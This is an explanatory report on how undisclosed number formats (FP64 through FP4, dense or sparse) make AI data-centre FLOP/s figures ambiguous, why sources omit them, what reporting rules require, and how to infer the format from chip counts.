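# Tracking AI data-centre compute when the numerical precision is not disclosed

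## What a FLOP/s figure measures and how number formats change it

An AI data centre houses large numbers of specialised chips, on which companies train AI models and run them for users. People usually describe its size by its computing power, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). An operation is one addition or multiplication, and "floating-point" refers to the way computers store numbers, which is similar to scientific notation in binary. A single modern chip reaches hundreds or thousands of teraflops (a teraflop is 10^12 FLOP/s), and a large site reaches exaflops, or EFLOPS (10^18 FLOP/s). Researchers and governments add up these figures to estimate how much AI computing power a company or a country has.

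The figure depends heavily on how long the numbers are. A chip can work with numbers of 64, 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits (binary digits), and it processes shorter ones much faster. Engineers call the length and layout of a number its format, or more loosely its precision. NVIDIA's H100 chip supplied more than half the performance in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) by July 2024. Together, 10,000 H100s reach 0.34 exaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, 0.67 in 32-bit, 9.9 in 16-bit and 19.8 in 8-bit. An announcement of "20 exaflops" with no format could therefore describe roughly 10,000 H100s measured in 8-bit, 20,000 in 16-bit or 300,000 in 32-bit.

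### Where a peak rate comes from

The numbers in such announcements are usually theoretical peaks, meaning the chip count multiplied by the maker's maximum rate per chip. Pilz and colleagues compute a cluster's performance the same way, which doesn't require running the machine. NVIDIA's explainer *What Is an Exaflop?* distinguishes Rmax, the best speed a machine has demonstrated, from Rpeak, the theoretical maximum that real machines almost never reach. The Top500 list of supercomputers publishes both. Its benchmark, HPL, runs in 64-bit arithmetic, and for most of the list's history since 1993 readers could assume that a flop meant a 64-bit operation.

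The maker's rate per chip is the number of cores multiplied by the operations each core does per clock tick and by the clock speed. NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, has 6,912 general-purpose cores, according to slides from ALCF (2021), the computing facility of Argonne National Laboratory. Each core can do one multiplication and one addition on 32-bit numbers per tick. The clock runs at up to 1.41 GHz, so the chip peaks at 6,912 × 2 × 1.41 billion operations per second, or 19.5 teraflops. The chip also has 432 tensor cores, which only multiply small blocks of matrices, the bulk of the arithmetic in an AI model. NVIDIA's 16-bit peak for these cores is 312 teraflops, or 512 operations per tensor core per tick. NVIDIA bases these peaks on the boost clock of 1.41 GHz. They would be 22% lower at the base clock of 1.095 GHz recorded by Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database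 of AI chips.

### What the bits hold

A floating-point number consists of a sign bit, some exponent bits and some mantissa bits. The exponent bits set how large or small the number can be, and the mantissa bits set how many significant digits it keeps. The 64-bit format FP64 has 11 exponent bits and 52 mantissa bits, which gives about sixteen decimal digits. FP32 has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. The two common 16-bit formats are FP16, with 5 and 10, and BF16, with 8 and 7, which has the same range as FP32 but fewer significant digits. The format table in *Unit Scaling* (2023) lists NVIDIA's TF32 with 8 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, so despite its name it carries 19 bits of information, including the sign.

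An 8-bit number has so little room for both range and precision that designers want two layouts. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends E4M3 (4 exponent bits, 3 mantissa bits) for a model's weights, the numbers it learns, and for its activations, the intermediate results. For gradients, the corrections computed during training, it recommends E5M2, which has more range but less precision. For example, FP32 stores π as 3.1415927, FP16 and BF16 both store it as 3.140625, E4M3 as 3.25 and E5M2 as 3. INT8 is an integer format with 256 evenly spaced values, so chip makers count its operations in OP/s rather than FLOP/s.

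The usual 4-bit element can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. These values are too coarse for a model's weights on their own, so 4-bit formats store a shared scale factor for each small block of numbers. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a paper from NVIDIA, compares two such formats. MXFP4, an industry standard, stores one 8-bit scale for every 32 values. NVFP4, NVIDIA's own format, stores one for every 16, plus one for the whole matrix. With the block scales included, a "4-bit" value takes 4.25 bits in MXFP4 and 4.5 in NVFP4.

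Shorter numbers speed a chip up in two ways. The circuit that multiplies two mantissas grows roughly with the square of their length, so many more short multipliers fit into the same area of silicon. Shorter numbers also reduce the data moved between memory and the compute units. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat memory traffic and arithmetic speed as the two main performance limits that depend on bit length, and note that the arithmetic gets faster only on hardware with matrix units for the format in question.

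The speed of a number format is partly a design decision. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) puts the FP8 multiply-and-add circuit at 50% to 180% less efficient than its INT8 counterpart, yet NVIDIA quotes identical FP8 and INT8 rates for the H100. On its later Blackwell chips, 6-bit numbers run no faster than 8-bit ones. A format with fewer bits is sometimes slower, as on the Quadro GV100, a workstation card with the same Volta design as NVIDIA's V100 data-centre chip. Specifications from PNY (2018), which sold the card, list 118.5 teraflops on its tensor cores but only 59.3 trillion operations per second in INT8.

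### Peak rates by format

The V100, A100 and H100 dominated AI clusters in turn between 2019 and 2025. The table gives their rates in teraflops per chip, or trillions of operations per second for the integer formats. The V100 rates come from NVIDIA (2019), and the others from NVIDIA's A100 datasheet and H100 product page. Where a cell holds two numbers, the first is the dense peak and the second is the sparse peak. The last column gives Blackwell's speeds relative to its own BF16 rate, from the NVFP4 paper. A dash means these documents list no rate.

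| Format and circuit | V100 (SXM2) | A100 | H100 (SXM) | Blackwell, relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, general cores | 7.8 | 9.7 | 34 | – |
| FP64, tensor cores | – | 19.5 | 67 | – |
| FP32, general cores | 15.7 | 19.5 | 67 | – |
| TF32, tensor cores | – | 156 / 312 | 494 / 989 | – |
| FP16, tensor cores | 125 | 312 / 624 | 989 / 1,979 | – |
| BF16, tensor cores | – | 312 / 624 | 989 / 1,979 | 1× |
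| FP8, tensor cores | – | – | 1,979 / 3,958 | 2× |
| INT8, tensor cores | – | 624 / 1,248 | 1,979 / 3,958 | – |
| INT4, tensor cores | – | 1,248 / 2,496 | – | – |
| FP4, tensor cores | – | – | – | 4× (GB200), 6× (GB300) |

Halving the number of bits doubles the H100's rate between FP16 and FP8, but between FP32 and FP16 the rate rises almost fifteenfold, from 67 to 989 teraflops. On the A100 it rises sixteenfold. Most of that increase has nothing to do with bit length, because the FP32 rate is for the general cores and the FP16 rate is for the tensor cores. On the A100, switching to the tensor cores raises the rate eightfold, from 19.5 teraflops in FP32 to 156 in TF32, and the shorter FP16 format then doubles it. US chip export rules use a measure called total processing performance, which is based on the rate multiplied by the bit length. This calculation gives the A100 4,992 in FP16, INT8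 and INT4, but 624 in FP32.

Confusing 16-bit and 32-bit figures is therefore the more serious mistake. Taking a 16-bit figure for an 8-bit one gives an error of a factor of two, whereas confusing it with FP32 gives a factor of about fifteen. Even "single precision", the traditional name for FP32, is ambiguous. NVIDIA's H100 page lists 67 teraflops for FP32 but also advertises one petaflop (1,000 teraflops) of single-precision matrix multiplication, which is the sparse TF32 rate from the same table. "FP16" is also ambiguous, though the gap is smaller. The A100's general cores do 78 teraflops in FP16, while its tensor cores do 312. Epoch AI therefore keeps tensor and non-tensor rates in separate fields of its hardware database.

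Chip makers sometimes publish a FLOP/s figure without naming its number format. NVIDIA calls the V100's 125 teraflops "Tensor Performance" in its datasheet and "Deep Learning" on a later product page. But the ALCF slides list FP16 as the only format that the V100's tensor cores support, so 125 teraflops must be a 16-bit rate.

The model name alone does not determine the peak figure either. The PCIe version of the H100, a card for ordinary servers, has a sparse FP16 peak of 1,513 teraflops, about a quarter less than the 1,979 for the SXM version in the table. This gap is much smaller than the errors caused by assuming the wrong format, but it is large enough to throw off attempts to match a quoted total to a chip count.

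### Dense and sparse peaks

The higher number in many cells is the rate when half of a model's weights are zero. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so a chip can skip those multiplications if it can locate the zeros. The tensor cores of the A100 and H100 can do this when the zeros follow a fixed pattern, which Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, describes as two zero weights in every group of four. NVIDIA counts the skipped operations as done, which doubles the advertised rate. Models do not come with their zeros in this pattern, so someone has to remove weights to fit it. Otherwise, the chip delivers the dense rate at most.

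NVIDIA leads with the sparse rates. On its H100 page, an asterisk marks every tensor-core rate from TF32 down, and a reader who misses the footnote will take the chip's 16-bit speed to be twice its dense rate. Reposted figures can also differ from other sources. Manuals+'s *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a repost of the PCIe card's datasheet, keeps the note that rates without sparsity are half as high, but it lists TF32 at 51 teraflops, while Spheron lists 378 dense and 756 sparse.

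Assuming sparsity doubles a chip's rated FLOP/s, and so does switching from FP16 to FP8. The H100's dense FP16 rate is 989 teraflops, and either change raises it to 1,979. If a company announces 1,000 H100s and 2 exaflops, the total could therefore be FP16 with sparsity or FP8 without it. The A100 has a similar overlap. NVIDIA (2020) rates a server with eight A100s at 2.5 petaflops in TF32 with sparsity, which is also eight times the chip's dense FP16 rate. Pilz and colleagues avoid the problem in their own calculations by using only non-sparse rates, but company announcements may not follow the same convention.

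### How training moved to shorter formats

A chip's peak FLOP/s in a given format is useful to a customer only if their software can use that format, and this has changed over time. According to Pilz and colleagues, developers trained AI models mainly in 32-bit formats until the 2010s, moved to 16-bit formats late in that decade and by 2025 seemed to be moving to 8-bit. The V100 helped developers move to 16-bit by multiplying matrices in FP16 and adding up the results in FP32, a combination known as mixed precision. According to *FP8-LM* (2023), NVIDIA, Arm and Intel published a shared FP8 specification in September 2022. The H100 was NVIDIA's first data-centre chip built to train in FP8.

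It is unclear how widely developers use 8-bit training. In 2025, NVIDIA's researchers called it widely adopted, but Pilz and colleagues could not tell when it had become common because developers usually do not report their training precision. NVIDIA probably knows more than outsiders about how its customers train, but it also has a commercial interest in FP8 because it sells hardware that supports it. The best-known public case is DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model that Wang and colleagues cite as proof that FP8 can be used to train frontier models.

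Training described as "8-bit" also does only part of its work in 8-bit formats. In the fullest FP8 set-up that *Delta-Matching* (2026) tests, the matrix multiplications run in FP8, while the master copy of the weights, the optimiser state and the summing of gradients across chips stay in FP32. Normalisation, embeddings and the output layer also stay out of FP8. Datasheets list twice as many FLOP/s for FP8 as for BF16, but the training speed-up is smaller because only some of the work runs in FP8. *Puro-2B* (2026), a project that trained a small language model on consumer graphics cards, ran 72% of its computation in FP8. Halving the time of 72% of the work would make training 1.56 times as fast, and the measured speed-up at the 1.7-billion-parameter scale was 1.36 times.

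Four-bit training has moved quickly from experiment to real use, mostly at NVIDIA. In the 2025 NVFP4 paper, a 12-billion-parameter model trained in NVFP4 on 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the same model trained in FP8. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports stable NVFP4 training up to 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens. To check how this affected quality, the team copied the partly trained model at three points, continued training the copies in BF16 for 74 billion tokens and compared the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce. The gap averaged under 0.4%. This is reassuring but indirect evidence, because nobody trained the whole model a second time in BF16, and the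 copies had already been trained on trillions of tokens in 4-bit.

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, October 2026) concludes that there is still no definitive solution for training in NVFP4. Training collapsed after 300 billion tokens when every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model was in NVFP4. With the last 15% of the layers in BF16, it stayed stable and finished with a loss within 1.2% of the BF16 run. The ranking of methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, so small, quick tests can mislead. AMD, NVIDIA's main American rival, is at an earlier stage. Its researchers Wang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model in simulated MXFP4, which reproduces the rounding errors of 4-bit arithmetic without its speed. Their run needed 5% more steps than BF16 to reach the same target.

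None of this work demonstrates a whole training run at four or six times the BF16 speed, the speedup that the Blackwell column of the table might suggest. The 2025 NVFP4 paper does not cover running speed. Chip makers wrote or co-wrote nearly all of the 4-bit papers.

Running a finished model requires less numerical precision than training one. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares the same released model in BF16 and in the 4-bit format NVFP4. Both versions score 52.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and on most of the other tests they are within about 1.5 points of each other. The 4-bit version does worst on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, where it scores 2.4 points lower. A data centre that mostly serves users may therefore benefit from its 4-bit FLOP/s, even though that figure overstates what it can do in training.

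### Three meanings of a facility's precision

"The precision of a data centre" may refer to the number format its workloads use, which outsiders can almost never find out. Developers rarely publish it, a cloud site runs jobs for many customers at once, and a single training run mixes FP32, BF16 and FP8 or FP4. The owner's habits aren't a reliable guide either. For example, NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano, the smallest model in its family, in BF16 and the two larger models in NVFP4.

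They may instead mean the formats that the chips support. These are public once the chip model is known, but they seldom narrow the possibilities much, since the A100's tensor cores alone handle FP64, TF32, BF16, FP16, INT8, INT4 and binary numbers. The list of supported formats is more useful for ruling formats out. A site made up of V100s can't have an FP8 peak, so a high figure for it needs another explanation.

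For anyone tracking compute, the most important format is the one used to calculate the quoted figure. It determines which per-chip rate to divide by when estimating a chip count, and how to convert the site's compute into H100-equivalents, which express performance as a multiple of one H100's. This format can't be determined from the hardware, because it depends on how the announced figure was calculated. The owner of 1,000 H100s might train in BF16 but quote 2 exaflops because someone copied the chip's FP8 rate from a brochure. If the owner later switched all training to FP8, the site would do more useful work per day, but the quoted figure would stay the same.

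## Why public sources leave out the precision

Outsiders can work out how a facility's FLOP/s figure was calculated only if a public source names the number format or gives enough detail to infer it. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* lists its database's sources as machine learning papers, news articles, press releases and existing supercomputer lists. Pilz and colleagues, who built the original dataset, also used benchmark results and gpulist.ai, a site that advertises GPU clusters for rent. Their automated searches covered more than 20,000 websites and found about 2,500 possible mentions of AI supercomputers.

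### What each kind of source contains

Leaving out the precision does little harm if a source names the chip and gives the number of chips, because anyone can then calculate the peak in any format. The omission becomes a problem when a source gives only a total in exaflops. The table lists what the main kinds of source usually contain.

| Source | Usual contents | Is the precision clear? |
|---|---|---|
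| Top500 entry | Measured and peak speed, type of accelerator, number of cores | Yes, 64-bit |
| MLPerf entry | Chip type and number, time taken on a standard AI task | No FLOP/s figure, but the chip is known |
| Press release or company blog | A chip count, a total in exaflops, or both | Sometimes |
| News article | Figures from a press release or an unnamed source, often with cost and power | Rarely |
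| Building or power permit | Megawatts, floor area, backup generators | No computing figure at all |
| Paper about an AI model | Sometimes the chips used and the training time | Rarely |
| Rental listing | Chip type and number on offer | No FLOP/s figure, but the chip is known |
| Total for a city or computing zone | One figure for several sites | Often not |

Top500 entries have a known precision because the list uses a 64-bit benchmark. But participation is voluntary, and Pilz and colleagues point out that companies have little reason to take part. Running the benchmark takes up machines and engineers that could be training or serving AI models.

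A 64-bit result is also a poor guide to performance in shorter formats. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku are close on the Top500 benchmark, at 0.56 and 0.44 exaflops. In FP8, Pilz and colleagues put Eagle at 29 exaflops and Fugaku at 4.3, almost seven times lower, because Fugaku has no GPUs or other chips designed for low-precision work. So the precision of a Top500 figure is known, but readers can't tell from the entry how the machine would perform on AI work unless it also identifies the accelerators.

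MLPerf, a set of AI benchmarks from the industry group MLCommons, is closer to what AI data centres do. Its results are running times on real models, so there is no FLOP/s figure to misinterpret. But participation is also voluntary, and Pilz and colleagues found too few submissions to track trends.

Company announcements vary much more. Some give a chip model but only a vague number. In 2020, Amazon's cloud business described its clusters as having "more than 4,000" A100s, and in 2024 the cloud company Vultr advertised "thousands" of AMD's MI300X chips. The reader can calculate a minimum of 1.25 exaflops in 16-bit for the Amazon clusters, but Vultr's total could be 2,000 chips or 9,000, an uncertainty larger than the factor of two between FP16 and FP8.

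Other announcements give only electrical power. Epoch AI's record for Stargate UAE, a planned site in Abu Dhabi, quotes an announcement of a "1-gigawatt compute cluster" on a 5-gigawatt campus. The quotation does not name a chip or give a FLOP/s figure, so the record's values of 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 16-bit and twice that in 8-bit must be estimates. Power figures are also ambiguous, because some owners count only the computing equipment and others include cooling and conversion losses.

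Papers about AI models rarely make the training precision clear either, and many developers leave out the hardware too. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, searched the documentation, code and linked papers of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They found no sign of the training chips for more than 40% of the models. They also note that Epoch AI lists the training hardware for only 38% of the closed models in its database of notable AI models.

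The true level of disclosure is probably lower than 60%, because Ríos and colleagues counted indirect signs. They took a mention of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming software, as sufficient evidence that a model was trained on NVIDIA chips. This identifies the manufacturer but not the type of chip, such as a V100 or an H100, or the number format. However, the audit may not reflect how the biggest developers behave, because many popular downloads are small models that never needed a large data centre. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have public links to chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon, but neither discloses which hardware it used for which model.

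### Chinese announcements

Chinese sources omit the precision most often. Pilz and colleagues, whose data run to early 2025, report that official Chinese announcements often leave out the type and number of chips, and that performance figures often come without a precision. If an announcement gives "2 exaflops" without a precision or a chip type, the reader cannot rule out formats the hardware lacks or check the total against a plausible number of chips.

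Computing zones sometimes report one total for several separate campuses, and that total may mix precisions. If one campus contributes an FP64 figure for a scientific machine and another an FP16 figure for an AI cluster, nobody can convert the sum to a common precision without the separate figures. Some Chinese sources count server racks instead, which Pilz and colleagues could not easily convert into chips. A rack might hold 72 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips or a stack of ordinary servers with no AI chips.

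Pilz and colleagues met the same problems in other countries, but less often. Their figures suggest that the Chinese data depend heavily on performance claims alone. They estimate that their dataset covers 10–20% of China's total 16-bit performance but only about 2% of the NVIDIA chips made for the Chinese market, such as the H800 and H20. Chinese-made chips and older NVIDIA models explain some of this difference, but they also say that Chinese systems are especially likely to enter the dataset with a reported performance and no chip type. This makes the 10–20% estimate uncertain, because it rests partly on figures whose precision they had to assume.

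### Commercial secrecy

AI companies may not want competitors to know how much computing power they have. According to Pilz and colleagues, companies publish promotional posts about some of their systems but are vague about the number and size of the largest ones. They also have little reason to publicise their smaller sites.

The best evidence for this comes from comparing chips that companies sell with chips that they keep. NVIDIA and AMD want to advertise successful customers. Google mostly uses its AI chips, called TPUs, in its own data centres, so it gains less from publicity. Pilz and colleagues' dataset includes an estimated 20–37% of all H100s made by the end of 2024 and 18% of AMD's MI300 chips, but under 4% of Google's TPUs. They searched for the H100 by name, which may have raised its share, but this objection doesn't apply to the AMD figure. The TPU figure is less certain because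 it relies on a guess that Google had made at least 4 million of them.

Coverage also varies a lot between companies that buy the same chip. The dataset contains about 43% of the H100s that Meta is reported to own and none of Apple's. Some of this variation may come from errors in the public estimates, which Pilz and colleagues could not verify.

This kind of secrecy explains missing sites and chip counts better than it explains a missing precision. A company that has announced "20 exaflops" tells competitors little more by adding "in FP8", unless they also know which chip it uses. It could hide the size of the site by leaving out the total. When a company publishes a total without the precision, carelessness or a wish to impress seems a more likely reason than secrecy.

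### Sanctions and export controls

Chinese owners have had a more specific reason to keep quiet. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, announcements of new Chinese supercomputers often led to US sanctions. The US government put the computer maker Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and several national supercomputing centres on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names. In 2022, Chinese owners stopped submitting systems to the Top500, so outsiders lost the one source that reliably gives the precision of a performance figure. Pilz and colleagues presume that the owners wanted to avoid scrutiny and sanctions.

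In October 2022 the US also began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled more than 100,000 AI chips in one year. An owner who has smuggled chips has a reason not to name them, and can still advertise the site's size by giving a total in exaflops.

There is some direct evidence that Chinese sources react to foreign attention. Pilz and colleagues withheld their method for finding Chinese systems because websites cited in earlier public reports had been redacted or replaced with malware. Epoch AI hides the names of Chinese systems and rounds their numbers to one significant figure, partly so that owners do not remove information. The rounding makes the data less useful to other researchers, since anything from 1.5 to 2.5 exaflops appears as 2, a range nearly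 wide enough to hide the difference between FP16 and FP8.

The effect of greater secrecy on the amount of data is less clear. The number of Chinese systems added to the dataset fell in 2021 and 2022 but rose again in 2024, and the estimated coverage stayed between 10% and 20% throughout. Pilz and colleagues conclude that secrecy has not reduced their coverage much. But coverage measures only how much computing power they found, so it would not have changed if owners had kept announcing totals but stopped naming the chips.

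### "AI exaflops"

Owners who want publicity have an incentive to quote large numbers without stating the precision. The owner of 10,000 H100s can truthfully quote 39.6 exaflops, the sparse FP8 peak, which is more than a hundred times the FP64 figure. Marketing departments often call the higher figures "AI performance" or "AI exaflops", so readers can tell that the figure isn't FP64 but not which format it uses.

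For example, Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, is advertised at 10 AI exaflops. It has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper units, each with an H100-generation GPU. Multiplying 2,560 by the GPU's sparse FP8 rate of 3,958 teraflops gives 10.1 exaflops. The dense 16-bit peak would be about 2.5 exaflops, and Venado reached roughly 0.1 exaflops on the Top500's 64-bit benchmark. Recording the advertised figure in a database as 16-bit performance would overstate the machine by a factor of four.

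When Google announced its Ironwood TPU in April 2025, it said a full pod of 9,216 chips reaches 42.5 exaflops, more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer, at 1.7 exaflops. The Ironwood figure is a theoretical peak in FP8, while the El Capitan figure is a measured speed in 64-bit arithmetic. El Capitan has 44,544 AMD MI300A chips, which AMD rates at about 1.96 petaflops each in FP8, so its FP8 peak is around 87 exaflops, twice that of the Ironwood pod.

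Vendors have a reasonable argument for quoting low-precision figures. Few AI developers need 64-bit arithmetic, and Pilz and colleagues criticise the Top500 benchmark as a measure of AI supercomputers. El Capitan's 1.7 exaflops on that benchmark would badly understate its performance on AI models. This justifies quoting an FP8 peak to AI customers if the format is stated, but not dividing that peak by another machine's 64-bit result.

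Publicity makes high figures more likely, but an unlabelled figure may not be the largest one available. Outsiders can identify the formats used for Venado and Ironwood, but both figures come from organisations presenting new hardware to the public. A provincial government adding up its computing capacity for a planning document may follow a different convention, and the market research firm IDC uses 16-bit for its estimate of China's total.

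### Where the label gets lost

The format can also disappear after the owner has published it. A press release may give the format in a footnote, as NVIDIA's H100 page does for sparsity, and a journalist who copies the headline number will omit it. Shortening "10 exaflops of AI performance" to "10 exaflops" makes the number look like a Top500 figure. This explanation has the least evidence of all those given here. Testing it would require comparing a large sample of news reports with the press releases they were based on.

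Researchers can also leave out the precision when they collect data from sources that state it. Pilz and colleagues publish the prompts they gave to the AI systems that helped collect theirs. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract each cluster's name and the number and type of its chips from web pages. For further details, they asked Perplexity, an AI search service, "How many AI FLOP/s could it do?" Neither prompt mentions precision, so an answer of "5 exaflops" would have met the second request even if the original page specified FP8.

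This probably did limited damage to the final dataset. An Epoch AI staff member rechecked the entries for more than 500 key systems, including most of the Chinese ones, and the database has a field for a quotation from the source. But people who ask an AI system about a data centre without checking the answer may get a number without its format, even though the format is given on a linked page.

### Reporting rules

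Owners can omit the precision partly because the law seldom requires them to publish computing capacity at all. The US came close in October 2023, when President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make companies report the location and total computing power of large clusters, though only to the government. Until the department set its own criteria, the order applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 "integer or floating-point operations per second" for training AI.

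The order did not specify the precision of the operations it counted. At the H100's dense rates, a cluster would need about 101,000 chips to reach the threshold in FP16, about 51,000 in FP8 and almost 1.5 million in FP32. Counting sparse FP8 operations would lower the number to about 25,000. A company with 60,000 H100s could have argued either that it had to report or that it did not. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

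The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to send data to a European database every year. Most of the required data concern energy, water and heat. Operators must also report "ICT capacity for servers", measured as a score from SERT, a test of how efficiently servers use energy. They do not have to report FLOP/s or a number format.

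A SERT score also largely leaves out the chips that matter for AI. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, explains that the reported capacity is the number of transactions per second in tests of the server's CPU, its general-purpose processor. A UK government document on checking server efficiency notes that SERT has no tests for accelerator cards. The European standard *Energy Efficiency measurement methodology and metrics for servers* excludes supercomputing systems and servers with built-in accelerators from its scope. Two data centres with the same CPUs could therefore report similar capacities even if one also had 10,000 H100s.

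Operators have struggled to report even this measure. The Uptime Institute reports that Equinix, a large data-centre company, told its tenants to submit transactions per second per watt, although the regulation asks for transactions per second. In a June 2026 disclosure for a data centre in France, Verizon (2026) gives renewable energy use to the nearest kilowatt-hour (10,943,936) but "N/A" for server capacity. The company may have had nothing to report, because the requirement covers only servers installed after the regulation took effect in June 2024.

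Better reporting would not help outsiders much under the current rules, because the Commission and national governments must keep database entries for individual sites confidential. The public gets totals and averages for each country and the EU, which include power, energy and water use but not server capacity. The largest size category starts at 10 megawatts, so a gigawatt AI campus falls into the same group as a site one-hundredth its size.

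A new EU labelling scheme will make some information about individual data centres public, but probably not their computing power. According to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026), the Commission announced the scheme on 21 September 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council have two months to examine it. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027 and will grade each site from A to G on energy and water efficiency.

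The March 2026 draft, in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), lists sixteen items for the label, none of which is computing capacity, and leaves the SERT measure unchanged. Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026) describes new indicators for nuclear energy as the main change between the draft and the final version, so the final label is unlikely to include a FLOP/s figure. According to the law firm Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), the July draft requires the Commission to review the scheme by the end of 2028 and to consider adding indicators of how well the computing equipment performs. An indicator based on SERT would still not cover the GPUs, and one based on FLOP/s would need to specify a number format.

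## Working out the precision behind one facility's figure

When a source leaves out the number format, readers can sometimes work it out from the type and number of the facility's chips, if that source or another gives them. Dividing the quoted total by the number of chips gives a rate per chip. The maker's datasheet lists the chip's peak rate in each format, and usually only one of these rates is close to the result.

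### The chip-count test

1. Find the chip model, including its exact variant, and the number of chips that the quoted total covers.
2. Divide the total by the number of chips.
3. Compare the result with the chip's datasheet rate in every format, both dense and sparse.
4. If one rate matches, record its format. If two formats share that rate, record a tie. If nothing matches, look for a mistake in the count, the model or the total.

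NVIDIA's supercomputer Eos is a good test case because the company first announced its performance without a format and named one later. HPCwire's *Nvidia Announces Eos Supercomputer* (2022) quotes an NVIDIA marketing director promising "18 exaflops of AI performance" in March 2022. The design had 576 servers with eight H100s each, or 4,608 chips, which works out to 3.91 petaflops per chip. The H100's sparse FP8 rate is 3.96 petaflops and its next-highest rate is half that, so the figure must be sparse FP8.

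In *NVIDIA Eos Revealed*, a post on the company's blog, Boyle confirms the number of servers and chips and gives the total as 18.4 exaflops in FP8, or 3.99 petaflops per chip. The post doesn't mention sparsity, but the per-chip figure suggests that the total assumes it, since Eos would reach only 9.1 exaflops at the dense FP8 rate. Its dense 16-bit peak is 4.56 exaflops, about a quarter of the stated total.

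At 3.958 petaflops each, 4,608 chips make 18.2 exaflops rather than 18.4, probably because NVIDIA used a rounder per-chip rate. NVIDIA (2024) gives the sparse FP8 rate as 4,000 teraflops in another version of the H100 datasheet, and 4,608 chips at that rate make 18.43 exaflops. A mismatch of 1% or 2% is therefore not a concern. Neighbouring formats usually differ by a factor of two, so the test often works even when the owner has rounded the total to one digit.

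A wrong chip count is more dangerous. NVIDIA used the name Eos for two machines, and the second has 10,752 H100s. The Next Platform, a trade publication, at first thought NVIDIA had diverted more than half of a single machine to other uses, and NVIDIA amended Boyle's post to explain that there were two. Dividing 18.4 exaflops by 10,752 gives 1.71 petaflops per chip. This is 14% below the sparse FP16 rate of the H100 SXM, the variant in these servers, so a careful reader would suspect a mistake. But it is within 3% of the sparse FP16 rate of the H100 NVL, another variant, which NVIDIA lists at 1,671 teraflops. Someone who overlooked the variant would think the figures matched and put the machine's 16-bit peak at about 9 exaflops, twice the true figure.

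Once the chip type and count are certain, converting the total no longer requires knowing its original format, but the test is still a useful check on the count. It also shows which convention the owner follows, which helps interpret the owner's other announcements if they name no chips.

Researchers who take the chip count from a database need to know where it came from. Epoch AI gives a primary chip quantity for 89% of the 482 clusters in its public dataset but a chip type for only 59%. Its total chip count field takes the largest of several values, one of which is calculated from the cluster's FLOP/s. Dividing the FLOP/s by a count calculated this way just gives back the rate that Epoch AI assumed. The dataset's quotations from sources are safer to use, but they too are available for only 59% of clusters. The share with a named owner is also 59%, so part of this gap probably comes from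 Epoch AI hiding details of Chinese systems rather than from a lack of information.

### Counting chips from a Top500 entry

If nobody has published the number of chips, a Top500 entry may provide it indirectly, because such entries usually give the machine's total number of GPU cores. Pilz and colleagues divided this total by the number of cores per chip and checked the method on machines whose chip counts they already knew.

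For NVIDIA chips, a Top500 "core" is a streaming multiprocessor, a block of many small arithmetic units, as The Next Platform's *Top500 Supers* explains. The H100 SXM has 132 of these blocks with 128 FP32 units in each, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator*. NVIDIA calls the small units cores, so dividing a Top500 core count by NVIDIA's figure of 16,896 would give a chip count 128 times too low. Wccftech lists 114 blocks for the PCIe H100, 108 for the A100 and 80 for the V100.

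Some TOP500 pages give only the total number of cores, including those in the CPUs. TOP500's *Microsoft Azure* lists 2,073,600 cores for Microsoft's Eagle. A server with two 48-core CPUs and eight H100s has 96 + 1,056 = 1,152 cores, so Eagle has 1,800 servers and 14,400 H100s. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, gave the same number of H100s, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft deploying equivalent of five 561 petaflops supercomputers every month*. Dividing all the cores by 132, the number in each H100, would give about 15,700 chips, 9% too many.

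This method counts only the chips that took part in the benchmark run. TOP500 lists 485,888 cores for Eos. Each server has two 56-core CPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia provides the first public view of its fastest AI supercomputer*. Including the GPU cores, that makes 1,168 cores per server. The run therefore used exactly 416 servers, or 3,328 H100s, which is 72% of the machine. The Next Platform estimated around 3,160 from the listed 64-bit peak, but the core count is probably more accurate because it gives a whole number of servers. Dividing the claimed 18.4 exaflops by 3,328 chips gives 5.5 petaflops each, more than an H100 can reach in any format, so the chip-count test shows that the count is too low.

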